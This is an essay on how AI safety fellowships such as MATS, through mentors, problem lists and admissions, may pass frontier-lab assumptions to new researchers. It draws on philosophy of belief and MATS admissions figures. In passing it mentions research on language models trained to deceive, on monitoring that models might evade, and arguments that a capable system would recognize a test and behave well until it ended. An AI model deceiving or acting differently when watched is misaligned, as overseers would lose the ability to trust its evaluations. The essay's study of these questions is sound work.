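# How fellowships, mentorship and hiring pass frontier-lab assumptions to new AI safety researchers

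## Training programs, frontier labs and the premises in question

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. The second problem is called alignment. Some researchers examine a model's internal computations to find out how it reaches its answers (interpretability). Others design monitoring that should work even if a model tries to evade it (AI control), or measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A smaller group runs no experiments and works on the mathematics of goals, agents and trust.

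Much of this research happens inside frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. Safety staff there study models that their employer builds and sells. Outside the labs, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and some university groups work on many of the same questions.

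Newcomers rarely enter AI safety through a university course. Universities teach machine learning widely, but few offer a program in AI safety. Many experienced researchers work for companies or nonprofits and so have no students, and much of the literature first appeared as posts on internet forums. Reading groups fill some of the gap, but they do not turn people into researchers. When the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started a training program in late 2021, it said the purpose was to help people move from finishing a reading group to a part-time or full-time job working on the problems. Three years later, Anthropic gave a similar reason for its own program, saying that many capable researchers and engineers wanted to move into safety work but did not know how.

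Newcomers usually enter AI safety research through a fellowship, a paid program of a few months in which they do research under a mentor. Since many mentors work at frontier labs, a fellow's first supervisor, first project and first job offer can all come from one company. That company may also have published a problem list, a set of research questions it recommends to others. Along with technical skill, a fellow could pick up the company's assumptions about where AI is going and what research is worth doing.

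### A fellowship from application to paper

MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, grew out of the Stanford program and publishes its terms in unusual detail. It reports 631 alumni. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. That year's summer cohort was its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

The MATS program is full time and lasts ten to twelve weeks. For the twelve-week cohort that begins in January 2027, it offers fellows $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. They also get a compute budget to rent processors and pay for access to models, worth up to $16,000 a month in technical streams and $8,000 a month in the others. Funding has risen quickly since summer 2026, when fellows received $15,000 and a $12,000 compute budget for the whole twelve weeks.

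Applicants to MATS first fill in a general form and take a 20-minute reasoning test. The form asks for two long written answers, the names of two referees, and a choice among seven tracks, such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Applicants to the empirical track then take one or two standard assessments of coding and "research taste", the ability to tell a promising question from a poor one. Those who pass apply to particular streams, each led by one mentor or a group of mentors who have their own projects and choose their own fellows. Mentors read the applications, often hold interviews or set further tests, and rank the people they want. Applicants rank the streams, and MATS matches the two sets of preferences. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. It does not require prior experience in AI safety.

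How fellows get a project depends on the stream. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, Anthropic opens the program in its stream with a session where researchers pitch projects. Fellows spend about a week trying some out, submit their preferences and start on an assigned project in the second week, usually with the person who pitched it as their main mentor. A stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigns fellows a direction and lets them choose the tactics. One of the biosecurity mentors gives fellows wide latitude to propose their own topic, subject to his agreement.

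After that, a fellow meets the mentor for at least an hour a week and writes to them on Slack in between. Fellows usually also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a MATS employee who tracks progress and helps when the work gets stuck. The program also includes seminars and workshops. Under the terms for autumn 2026, which MATS also prints on its page *Summer 2022*, fellows write a report by the middle of the program on their project's threat model (how the harm in question would come about), deliverables and theory of change (how the research would end up reducing risk).

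At the end, fellows present their results at a symposium. Few finish a paper in ten weeks, but those who get an extension can use it to finish one. An extension provides six to twelve more months of funded work with mentorship, and roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for one in recent cohorts received it. In the Anthropic stream, the extended project usually ends in a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author.

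### Other ways in

MATS has several neighbors, and some people pass through more than one of them.

- The Anthropic Fellows Program has Anthropic's own researchers as mentors. It began in 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, and for its May and July 2026 cohorts Anthropic offered $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. Fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces.
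- The Astra Fellowship brings fellows to Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, to work full time with mentors from labs and nonprofits.
- SPAR runs part-time, mostly remote research projects that a student can fit around a degree.
- ARENA is a bootcamp of a few weeks in London. It teaches the engineering that safety experiments require, with no research mentor, so it prepares people for fellowships more than it replaces them.
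- LASR Labs puts small teams together in London for about three months to write a paper under a supervisor.
- Lab residencies are salaried, fixed-term posts inside a company, for people who come from another field.

### How the mentor pool changed

MATS began with a trial in late 2021 in which Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. SERI asked the discussion leaders of a reading course on AI safety to suggest promising participants, interviewed them, and paid those it chose for ten hours a week over six weeks. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each rewrote and expanded a research post he had picked. Hubinger then decided who would go on to a two-month program on problems from his own list. The organizers wanted more people in "alignment theory", which to them meant reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. Participants thus depended on one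 mentor for the reading, the problems and the decision on who advanced, before frontier labs had any part in the program.

MATS's mentors shifted roughly from independent theorists to company employees, but the first full cohort, in summer 2022, already included lab staff. MATS names OpenAI among the employers of that cohort's seven mentors, along with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two nonprofits that lean toward theory. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's call for that cohort, lists the theorists John Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong, as well as Hubinger, Beth Barnes, Leo Gao and Alex Gray. MATS's *Winter 2023* lists 17 mentors for the next winter, some of them from Anthropic.

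| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Employers of mentors that MATS names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | OpenAI, ARC, MIRI, EleutherAI, Aligned AI |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | Anthropic, MIRI, ARC, Redwood Research |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | Anthropic, UK AISI, Redwood Research, ARC, LawZero |

Turnover among mentors accounts for part of the shift. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* lists 17 mentors, nine of whom are also among the 15 that SERI MATS announced for summer 2023. Those missing from the later list include Armstrong, Nate Soares of MIRI and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, and the new names include Ethan Perez of Anthropic. These calls may not have named every mentor, so the count is rough.

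Mentors also changed jobs. Hubinger, a former research fellow at MIRI, now leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, according to MATS's profile *Evan Hubinger*. His published work ranges from pure theory to experiments on deliberately deceptive language models. Neel Nanda, a mentor since the winter of 2022–23, runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, as he writes in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*. Alex Turner became a mentor that same winter, when he was best known for theorems about why AI systems might seek power. By November 2023 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

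Turner has since left Google DeepMind. MATS's profile *Alex Turner* still places him there, but its more recent page *Team Shard* lists him as an independent researcher. His co-mentor on Team Shard, Alex Cloud, works at Anthropic. Cloud entered MATS as one of Turner's fellows in summer 2024, then became a co-mentor and got a job at the company. A program that recruits mentors from its alumni will have more mentors from the labs whenever the labs hire those alumni, without anyone at the program having to decide on it.

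The current mentor pool is broad. For summer 2026, MATS advertised mentors from eleven named organizations. Three were frontier labs (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), and the others included UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research, the RAND Corporation and the Centre for the Governance of AI. More recent mentors include an Oxford protein chemist and a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. These lists don't show what share of mentors labs employ, because one lab can supply a whole group of mentors, as Anthropic does. Theory also remains part of the training. ARC still takes fellows with a strong mathematical background, and one summer 2026 stream covered agent foundations, the theory of what goal-directed systems are and when people could justifiably trust them. Applicants to that stream were told that fit was roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical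 skill.

### The five lab premises

A lab premise is an assumption about AI or safety work that frontier-lab safety teams commonly build on. Five such premises are relevant here. No lab presents them as official doctrine, and many people outside the labs hold some or all of them.

1. Very capable AI will come soon from scaling present methods. "Soon" means years rather than decades. "Scaling" means more computing power, more data and more training of the kind that produced current models, without a fundamentally new idea. Someone who accepts this will favor projects that pay off within a few years over a theory that might take twenty.

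2. Experiments on present models are informative about later ones. If a team learns to detect deception in a model it has today, then the technique, or at least the lesson, should carry over to stronger successors. The contrary view is that the behavior that matters most will appear only in more capable or differently built systems, where the earlier results may fail. Nanda's stream relies on a careful version of the premise: he starts from what stands between the present and artificial general intelligence, and then selects the problems that researchers can make headway on with current models.

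3. The best safety work needs closeness to frontier models. Closeness can mean access to a model's internals or to unreleased versions, a large compute budget, or a desk near the people who decide how to train the next system. Anyone who doubts the premise thinks that openly available models, public interfaces or a whiteboard are enough for the most valuable work.

4. AI systems will do much of the alignment research. On this view human researchers need not solve alignment in full. They need to build AI assistants good enough to carry the work forward, and ways of checking what those assistants produce. That gives special weight to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems whose output they could not fully evaluate unaided.

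5. Labs will build these systems anyway, so helping them from inside is worthwhile. This joins a forecast to a practical judgment. The forecast is that development goes ahead whether or not a given safety researcher takes part. The judgment is that taking part then lowers the risk. A person can accept the first half and still refuse the job.

The premises support one another, though a researcher can accept some and reject others. For instance, short timelines make it more attractive to hand research over to AI systems, since people would have little time to do it all themselves. But someone could expect powerful AI within five years and conclude that nobody should work at a lab, or could happily work at one while expecting present methods to stall.

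Lab staff disagree among themselves about all five premises: how many years remain, how far results on one generation of models carry over to the next, which projects need inside access, how much of the research anyone could safely give to an AI system, and whether their own presence at the company does more good than harm. Two fellows whose mentors work at the same lab may therefore hear different reasons why their projects matter.

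## What it means for a premise to be passed on

People can accept the same lab premise for very different reasons. Imagine three fellows who spend a summer working on the same method for detecting deception in a language model. All three accept premise 2, that experiments on present models are informative about later ones, and someone asks each of them why.

One fellow replies that the method kept working when the team moved from a small model to a much larger one, and that she expects similar training to produce the next few generations of models. She would change her mind if the method failed on the next two models she tried. She holds the premise as a tested conclusion, which means she believes it because of evidence or argument that she has examined and could restate.

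Another fellow hasn't looked into it. He says his mentor has worked on four generations of models, predicted in advance which techniques would carry over, and was usually right. He would reconsider if those predictions started to fail. This is reasoned deference, which means holding a premise on the word of someone you have grounds to trust on that question. Those grounds must be specific to the question, since a mentor's skill at running experiments is not by itself a reason to trust her forecast of when very capable AI will arrive.

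The remaining fellow finds the question odd. Everyone around him works on current models, and it had never occurred to him that anyone might doubt their relevance. He holds the premise as an unexamined default, which shapes his work even though he has neither thought it through nor decided to trust someone else's judgment about it.

Most cases can be sorted by asking why someone holds a premise and what would change their mind. They hold a tested conclusion if they can give a reason for it and say what would overturn it. They are deferring with reason if they can instead name a person they trust, explain why that person is likely to be right about this, and say what would end that trust. If they can do neither, the premise is a default.

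The answers to these questions can mislead. A fellow who has heard the standard argument every week can recite it without ever having weighed it, so it helps to ask for the best objection as well. It can also be a mistake to assume that someone who can't state her reasons has none. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen points out in *Paradoxes of Conviction* that a rational person may have forgotten her grounds for a belief, or may sense that she has some she cannot yet put into words. The answers also don't show whether the premise is true, since a tested conclusion can be wrong and a default can be correct.

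### Trust and worked examples

Research could not go on without deference, even if it can look like a lazy substitute for testing. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would know less. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, used the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors. None had the time or skills to do all the work alone, so each had to take parts of the result on the others' word.

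Hardwig went further and said that he believed many things for which he had no evidence, because the world is too large, and his time and intellect too limited, to collect it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects the claim that the person who trusts them has no evidence. Almassi's view seems to better describe a fellow who defers for good reasons, because the fellow does have evidence, though it is about his mentor and not about the models. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, proposes a way for trust to give a person knowledge.

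A fellow with ten or twelve weeks cannot re-examine five large premises and also finish a project. A program can therefore reasonably let its fellows take premises on trust, as long as they can say whom they are trusting and why.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, described a way of learning that doesn't require anyone to state a premise. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and its 1969 postscript, he argued that students learn a science largely through exemplars, which are solved problems that they study and then imitate. Physics students often read a chapter, feel that they have understood it, and then can't do the exercises at the end. They know the law but can't yet see how a new problem resembles one they have already solved.

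Kuhn's illustration was Newton's second law, *f = ma* (force equals mass times acceleration). For a falling body, students have to write it as *mg = m d²s/dt²*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *s* the distance fallen and *t* time. For a pendulum of length *l* at angle *θ*, it becomes *mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²*. Students learn how to get from one case to the next by working through problems, often with a teacher's help, because memorizing *f = ma* doesn't show them how. Kuhn also thought that scientists who share exemplars can work together without agreeing on a set of underlying rules, or even trying to write one down.

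A fellow's first project can serve as an exemplar. Suppose her mentor gives her a paper in which researchers trained a small model to deceive and then checked whether further training removed the deception. He asks her to try a variation. From this she learns what a good question looks like, which controls a reviewer will want, and when a result is ready to show people. She also learns to see a deceptive small model as a stand-in for a deceptive future system, which requires assuming premise 2 even though nobody has told it to her.

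So a fellow can adopt a default assumption without examining it, even when nobody has tried to persuade her of anything. Kuhn did not consider this a defect in scientific training. Researchers who share exemplars can do detailed work instead of repeatedly debating the foundations of their field.

### Working as if a premise were true

A fellow can also build on a premise that she does not believe. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to premise 4, that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. She could spend her summer on scalable oversight, which she thinks would be worth 10 units if the premise is true and nothing if it is false, or on a project she thinks is worth 2 units either way. The oversight project has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she chooses it, although she thinks the premise is probably false. Other fellows choose a project because they want to learn a technique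 or because it was the one on offer.

A fellow who believes a premise and one who is only betting on it may do identical work, so you can't tell them apart from their papers. It is more useful to ask them how likely the premise is to be true, or what project they would recommend to a friend who doesn't have one.

What people say about themselves does not always settle whether they believe a premise either. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely endorse a claim while much of their behavior conflicts with it. It treats them as in-between cases, where it is not quite right to say either that they believe the claim or that they don't. A fellow could be in that position if she sincerely doubts premise 4 but chooses every project, collaborator and job as though it were certain. Her bet on the premise may also turn into a belief, since after a few years her skills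 and reputation will be worth most if the premise is true.

The mid-program report that MATS requires gives fellows a chance to distinguish between using a premise and accepting it. When they explain how their research would reduce risk, they can write "if AI systems take over much of the research", which leaves the premise open, or "since AI systems will take over much of the research", which commits them to it.

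### Selection and training

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a fellowship, and 50% of them hold some lab premise. The program admits 100 people, 70% of whom already hold the premise when they arrive. By the end, 80% do. An outsider could easily misread real numbers like these.

The gap between graduates and applicants is 30 percentage points. Of these, 20 points are a selection effect, because they were there before the program taught anything, and the other 10 are a training effect. Someone who compares only the graduates with the applicants may mistake the whole gap for a training effect.

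The selection effect can occur without anyone screening for opinions. If mentors prefer applicants who have already published on a topic, and people who publish on it tend to think it matters, then the mentors will admit more believers. The 20 points also leave out the earlier effect of who chooses to apply, since people who find the premise absurd may never do so.

The 10 points assigned to training are a net figure, so 12 fellows might have adopted the premise while 2 gave it up. Some fellows might also have changed their minds without the program, because they were reading about the new models released that summer. To find out, a researcher would need to follow similar people who did not attend. If their agreement rose from 70% to 74% over the same months, the program would account for only 6 of the 10 points.

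People who changed their minds during a program may have learned something true. A chemistry course leaves more students believing in atoms, and that isn't a flaw in the course. A training effect shows that a program changed what people think. Whether the program helped them depends on the evidence they saw and how they came to weigh it.

A head count also doesn't show whether people have examined the premise. Suppose 50 of the 70 believers arrived with it as an unexamined default, but only 20 of the 80 left that way. Both agreement and the number of people with good grounds for agreeing would have gone up. If 20 had arrived that way and 50 had left that way, the survey would show the same rise from 70% to 80%.

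### Cohen's choice of Oxford

Suppose a researcher finds that some of the difference comes from training. A graduate then learns that she would probably hold a different view if she had trained elsewhere. Should that make her less confident?

Cohen faced this question about his own education. In 1961 he could have done graduate work in philosophy at either Harvard or Oxford, and he chose Oxford mostly because moving from Montreal to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask whether any given claim was analytic or synthetic. An analytic sentence is true because of what its words mean, while the truth of a synthetic one also depends on facts about the world. *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) gives the examples "Ophthalmologists are doctors" (analytic) and "Ophthalmologists are rich" (synthetic).

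In his second year Cohen read a famous attack on the distinction by Willard Van Orman Quine, the leading philosopher at Harvard. He didn't want Quine to be right, but he also didn't want to believe something just because he wanted to. He studied Quine's arguments closely, read several replies, and decided that the arguments failed. Later he reflected that most people of his generation who had studied at Harvard rejected the distinction, and he could not believe that this was an accident. He thought students at each university had been especially impressed by the local reasons because they heard them in person from people they knew.

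Cohen's belief was a tested conclusion by the standard above, because he examined it seriously and could defend it, even though he may have picked it up as a habit in his first year. Yet he thought that a Harvard education would probably have led him to the opposite answer. So a fellow who has tested a premise may still hold it because of where they trained.

He set out the worry as an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

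1. It is not rational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason to prefer it when you cannot justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. In many cases, people can come to see that they hold their view because of their upbringing, and not because they have better grounds than those who hold the rival view.
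4. Those beliefs are therefore irrational.

The first step is hard to deny. Cohen supports the second by pointing out that your grounds are supposed to make your view more likely than not. They cannot do that if the grounds for a conflicting view are just as good.

The third step applies only to particular people and beliefs, not to everything learned from a teacher. Someone raised to believe that the earth is round might have believed it was flat if she had grown up among flat-earthers, but she can still point to overwhelming evidence for her view. Cohen's argument concerns someone who looks for better evidence for her own view than for the alternative and can't honestly find it.

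Cohen rejected the argument that an Oxford graduate has better grounds because Oxford taught him a deeper case for the distinction than outsiders hear. Harvard students, he reasoned, had presumably learned an equally deep case against it. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions (2008)* likewise concludes that you should lose your belief at once if you think the other side's reasons are just as weighty and each side merely knows its own reasons better.

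Cohen was not sure his argument was sound. He could not easily find the mistake in it, but he found it hard to accept that so many careful people were irrational.

### Replies from White, Elga and Vavova

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts by distinguishing what causes a belief from what justifies it, though one fact can do both. For example, he believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, and that memory is also a good reason to believe it.

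White doubts that learning what caused a belief is, by itself, a reason to question it. He thinks Cohen should be troubled by the disagreement, because intelligent people who know the arguments have reached the opposite conclusion. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) describes how White tested this idea on a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, so nobody there has been trained to disagree. Cohen still has good reason to think that such students would reject the distinction. White grants that this should worry Cohen, but only because it suggests that Harvard's professors would make a strong case against the distinction, which is still a worry about disagreement.

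White is also suspicious of anything like step 2 that requires people to defend a belief on grounds independent of the reasoning that led them to it. Nobody can do that for all their beliefs at once. He concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to rely on their own reasoning without an outside check, because otherwise they could hardly believe anything.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, thinks the answer depends on what the training did. In one version of his example, Harvard and Oxford teach the same standards of good reasoning, but students at both places break those standards by giving too much credit to the local experts. A scholar who learns this should become less confident. Elga compares the scholar to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk oxygen deprivation, which impairs judgment without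 warning. She should doubt her calculation even if it is flawless.

In the other version, the two universities teach different standards, and students apply them perfectly. Elga says the scholar need not lower his confidence in this case. The scholar may still feel uneasy, since at most one university's position can be justified and he had at least a 50% chance of ending up with an unjustified one. But to move from unease to doubt, he must assume that he has no good reason to think he was lucky unless he has an independent one. Elga replies that the same assumption would support doubt about nearly everything, and that choosing a graduate school by coin toss adds nothing to that general problem.

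Schechter is not convinced. In *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, he imagines two cases in which God gave him his standards of reasoning. In one, God chose the correct standards out of benevolence, and in the other, God chose them by tossing coins. Schechter has no independent proof of his standards in either case, but the coin tosses are much more unsettling. He thinks this is because they leave him with no explanation of why his standards would be right. Good reasoners care about such explanations, so learning that there isn't one should often lower their confidence, even if they have followed their standards perfectly.

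Vavova disagrees with White that doubts about where our beliefs come from are entirely about disagreement. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, there would be no dissenters, but people would still have reason to doubt what they believed. She gives the example of an experiment in which a volunteer reads data on pet therapy and concludes that it works. The experimenters then tell the volunteer that half the participants saw hidden images that made them misread the data. The volunteer can't infer that she was in the unaffected half because pet therapy works, since that relies on the judgment in question.

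Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. A stricter rule, requiring people to have independent proof that they are reliable, would lead to the general skepticism that White fears.

Her principle gives Cohen reason to worry. He thought the two universities were equally good at training philosophers. Since their graduates disagree, one university must be leading people astray, and he has no independent reason to think it is Harvard. If he had learned that Quine was so charismatic that his students accepted whatever he said, while Oxford's A. J. Ayer bored everyone, he could reasonably have kept his view.

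Sometimes the worry is real but too weak to justify giving up the belief. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these gray cases and argues that they give a person reason to investigate further. This is useful advice for new researchers, who usually have time to check a belief but rarely have enough evidence to settle it.

### Two fellows and a tie-break

Suppose Maya and Leo apply to the same fellowship with similar degrees and test scores and no firm view on premise 2. The two mentors like both applicants equally, and the applicants like both streams equally, so the organizers assign them by coin toss. Maya spends twelve weeks testing whether methods for detecting deception carry over from smaller models to larger ones. Leo spends his twelve weeks on the theory of goal-directed systems, including arguments that a sufficiently capable system would recognize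 a test and behave well until it was over.

Maya leaves convinced of premise 2. Leo leaves thinking that experiments on present models tell us little about the behavior that matters most. Suppose also that each would have left with the other's view if the coin had landed the other way. Selection can't then explain the difference between them. (With a real pair, nobody could be sure of this, because two people can drift apart for all sorts of reasons. It would take many such pairs to measure the effect of the streams.)

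Maya and Leo should first check that they really disagree, since Maya may have used premise 2 as a working assumption without ever believing it. If they do disagree, they should compare evidence. This may help them more than it would have helped Cohen, who had already read Quine, because Maya has seen results that are new to Leo, and he has worked through arguments that are new to her. After they share these, the disagreement may shrink or disappear, which would mean that the coin had mostly determined which part of the evidence each of them saw.

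If they still disagree, Elga would want to know whether they have the same standards. If both accept that a claim about future systems needs support from experiments and theory, but each has been too generous to the arguments of a mentor they admire, both should become less confident. If instead Maya has learned to give little weight to arguments that nobody can yet test, while Leo has learned to give little weight to tests on systems unlike the ones he worries about, Elga would let them both keep their views. Schechter would press each of them to explain why their stream was likely to teach the right standards, which is hard to do when a coin toss decided which stream they joined.

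Vavova's principle gives them a more practical approach, which is to set premise 2 aside and ask whether either stream was more likely to mislead its fellows. They can compare the mentors' predictions on other questions and check whether either stream read the strongest work on the other side. A company that builds current models may find it convenient to think that studying them is the way to make later ones safe, and a theorist who runs no experiments may find the opposite view just as convenient. If the fellows find no difference between the streams, both should move some way toward the middle.

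Maya and Leo can also wait for new models to test their views, whereas Cohen had no similar test for his view of analytic truth. Each could write down now which of Maya's methods will still work on the next generation of models. A clear failure should shake Maya's confidence, but a success need only move Leo a little, because he is concerned about systems more capable than any that either of them can test.

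All this assumes that Maya and Leo have examined the premise. If Maya accepts it on her mentor's word, the coin toss is a bigger problem for her, because if it had landed the other way, she would have trusted Leo's mentor instead. She needs a reason to prefer her mentor's judgment, and it must be one she could have recognized even if she had been in the other stream. If premise 2 is an unexamined default, she doesn't yet have reasons to compare with Leo's, and she may discover that she holds it by arguing with him.

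## Whether admission selects for agreement

Maya and Leo's fellowship assigned them to mentors by coin toss, but in real fellowships someone chooses the mentors, applicants decide which streams to apply to, and mentors choose among the applicants. Each choice could favor people who already hold a lab premise, which would create a selection effect.

MATS calls its system a "chain of trust". MATS staff choose advisors, the advisors rate people who apply to be mentors, the successful mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects. Staff oversee every step. This system lets staff run a program across many research areas without being experts in all of them, but a preference at the top of the chain can spread to every level below. If the advisors think that experiments on current models matter most, they will give high ratings to mentors who run such experiments, and those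 mentors will want fellows who can help with them.

### From advisors to fellows

MATS received applications from 87 people to mentor its winter 2024–25 cohort. Together they hoped for about 223 fellows, but MATS had planned for 80. Staff listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and got the 12 who were available. They came from nonprofits, lab safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Six worked on AI control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability and one on agent foundations, though most worked in several fields.

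Advisors mostly rated applicants in areas they knew. They scored each applicant from 1 to 10, suggested how many fellows that applicant should have, and declared any conflict of interest. The median applicant got ratings from four advisors. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more. It also accepted some applicants between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected its panel of advisors still had biases. In neglected fields, it paid special attention to the specialists' ratings.

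| Research area | Applied to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Fellows assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Governance and strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |

"Agency" here covers agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and how a system could learn human values. It is the most theoretical area, and it made up almost the same share of accepted mentors as of applicants. Interpretability's share fell the most between applicants and accepted mentors, even though it is a specialty of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A panel that simply favored the labs' own work would probably not have produced that result. But the advisors may not have caused it, since MATS had already decided after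 the previous winter to make interpretability less dominant.

The first three areas in the table mostly study current models, so they rely on premise 2. Of the applicants, 65% worked in these areas, as did 68% of the accepted mentors and 77% of the fellows. Most of the shift toward experiments therefore came from how many fellows each mentor got. That number depended on the advisors' recommendations and on how many fellows the mentors wanted, and a mentor with a lot of code to write may have use for more people. Research areas are only a rough guide to opinion, since people can do work that relies on a premise without believing it.

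In the comments on MATS's account, one reader objected that totals like these did not let an outsider audit the chain. He said he could learn very little about the advisors' judgment from knowing that some had worked at labs or were interested in control, and he asked for names. MATS replied that it had promised the advisors anonymity so that they could be frank, as in academic peer review. The reader suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named, and added that peer review had not been anonymous for most of the history of science.

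MATS later named ten of the twelve advisors, since two preferred to stay anonymous. The ten include Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. All ten also advised on the summer 2025 cohort, for which MATS named five more. MATS says it ignored any ratings advisors gave themselves. Outsiders can now judge the panel, but they can't see how any advisor rated any applicant.

The choice of mentors affects a cohort's apparent interests. In winter 2023–24, 44% of fellows' research was on interpretability, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the organizations fellows most wanted to see at a career fair. MATS said this was partly because many fellows were working on topics where the labs had leading teams. A critic who worked on AI policy replied that the program and its selection process had produced those interests. He thought MATS could have had a different cohort by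 recruiting more governance mentors. MATS said it had tried, approaching 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security for the next two cohorts, and that seven more people had expressed interest.

The program has also become much harder to enter for both mentors and fellows. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, about 44% for winter 2024–25 and 27% for winter 2026. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 57 mentors for that cohort, from 115 applications. The acceptance rate for fellows fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. When a program takes one applicant in twenty rather than one in three, mentors can hold out for a close fit instead of having to admit some people they are lukewarm about, so their preferences have more effect on who gets in.

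### An analysis of the summer 2026 applications

The most detailed evidence about who gets in is an unsigned analysis, dated 10 May 2026, that MATS (2026) appears to have produced for its own use. It is on a separate website, but it uses application records and mentors' ratings that an outsider would be unlikely to have, and it recommends how to choose the autumn 2026 cohort. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job notice from that September, describes in-house analyses of fellow admissions with heavy use of AI tools. This is consistent with MATS having produced the analysis but doesn't prove it.

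The analysis's conclusions also sometimes contradict its own figures, so the tables are a safer guide than the text around them. One part, *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, treats a reference from a government or policy organization as a bad sign, although applicants who had one did better than those who didn't.

*How many applicants made it to each stage?* starts with 2,203 applicants. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and graded the others against written criteria. Mentors received 804 applicants. At least one stream ranked 189 of them, meaning it listed them as people it wanted, and 126 got offers, or 5.7% of all applicants.

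MATS openly seeks people who share its concerns. It tells applicants that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment", and that they should already be familiar with accounts of how AI could cause serious harm. Its goal is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so it has a reason to prefer people with the same goal. Some critics want it to screen more strictly for this, because they worry that someone who doesn't understand the danger will take the training and then get a job making AI more powerful. Others in the field reply that people can build a useful research tool without believing in a catastrophe.

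The application for summer 2026 asked applicants to put a set of AI risks in order, and MATS scored them from 0 to 100 on how closely their order matched a reference ordering. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides 2,199 applicants into five groups by this score. The last column below is the number of applicants in each group multiplied by their chance of being ranked.

| Group by score | Applicants | Mean score | Chance that a stream ranked them | Number ranked (approx.) |
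|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% | 17 |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Third | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% | 37 |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% | 47 |
| Highest fifth | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% | 64 |

People in the highest fifth were about four times as likely to be ranked as those in the lowest. The table also allows an estimate of how far selection changed the average score. For all applicants, the mean is

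(449 × 40.5 + 438 × 57.9 + 440 × 69.7 + 449 × 81.2 + 423 × 94.8) / 2,199 ≈ 69.

For those whom a stream ranked, it is

(17 × 40.5 + 23 × 57.9 + 37 × 69.7 + 47 × 81.2 + 64 × 94.8) / 188 ≈ 77.

The second figure is based on the assumption that, within each fifth, the ranked applicants had the same average score as everyone else. If streams preferred high scorers within each fifth too, the true figure would be slightly higher. Either way, the average rose by about 8 points before the program began.

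The effect is real but weak. About 85% of people in the highest fifth were not ranked, and about 17 people in the lowest fifth were.

It is also unclear whether streams were choosing people for their opinions. Someone who has read widely about AI safety will probably give an answer closer to MATS's, and may also be better prepared to do the research. On the empirical track, the score that decided who reached the mentors combined research, technical and soft skills, but not answers to the risk question. Applicants with low risk scores who were eliminated at that stage will mostly have been eliminated because their skills scores were also low.

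According to the analysis, most of the effect arose before mentors chose anyone. If you picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random from the whole pool, the ranked one would have the higher risk score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the score made no difference. Among empirical applicants who had reached the mentors, the figure was 61%. The drop is small and the margins of error overlap, so the mentors' choices probably also added to the effect. The mentors may have been responding to the applicants' views or to something that went along with them, such as a better research proposal.

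Someone could agree with MATS about risk, matching its reference ordering exactly, and still reject all five lab premises. Some of the people most afraid of losing control of AI, for example, think nobody should work at a company building it. The 8-point rise is therefore good evidence that the people MATS selects are closer to its view of the risks, but only weak evidence about whether they share the assumptions of Anthropic or OpenAI.

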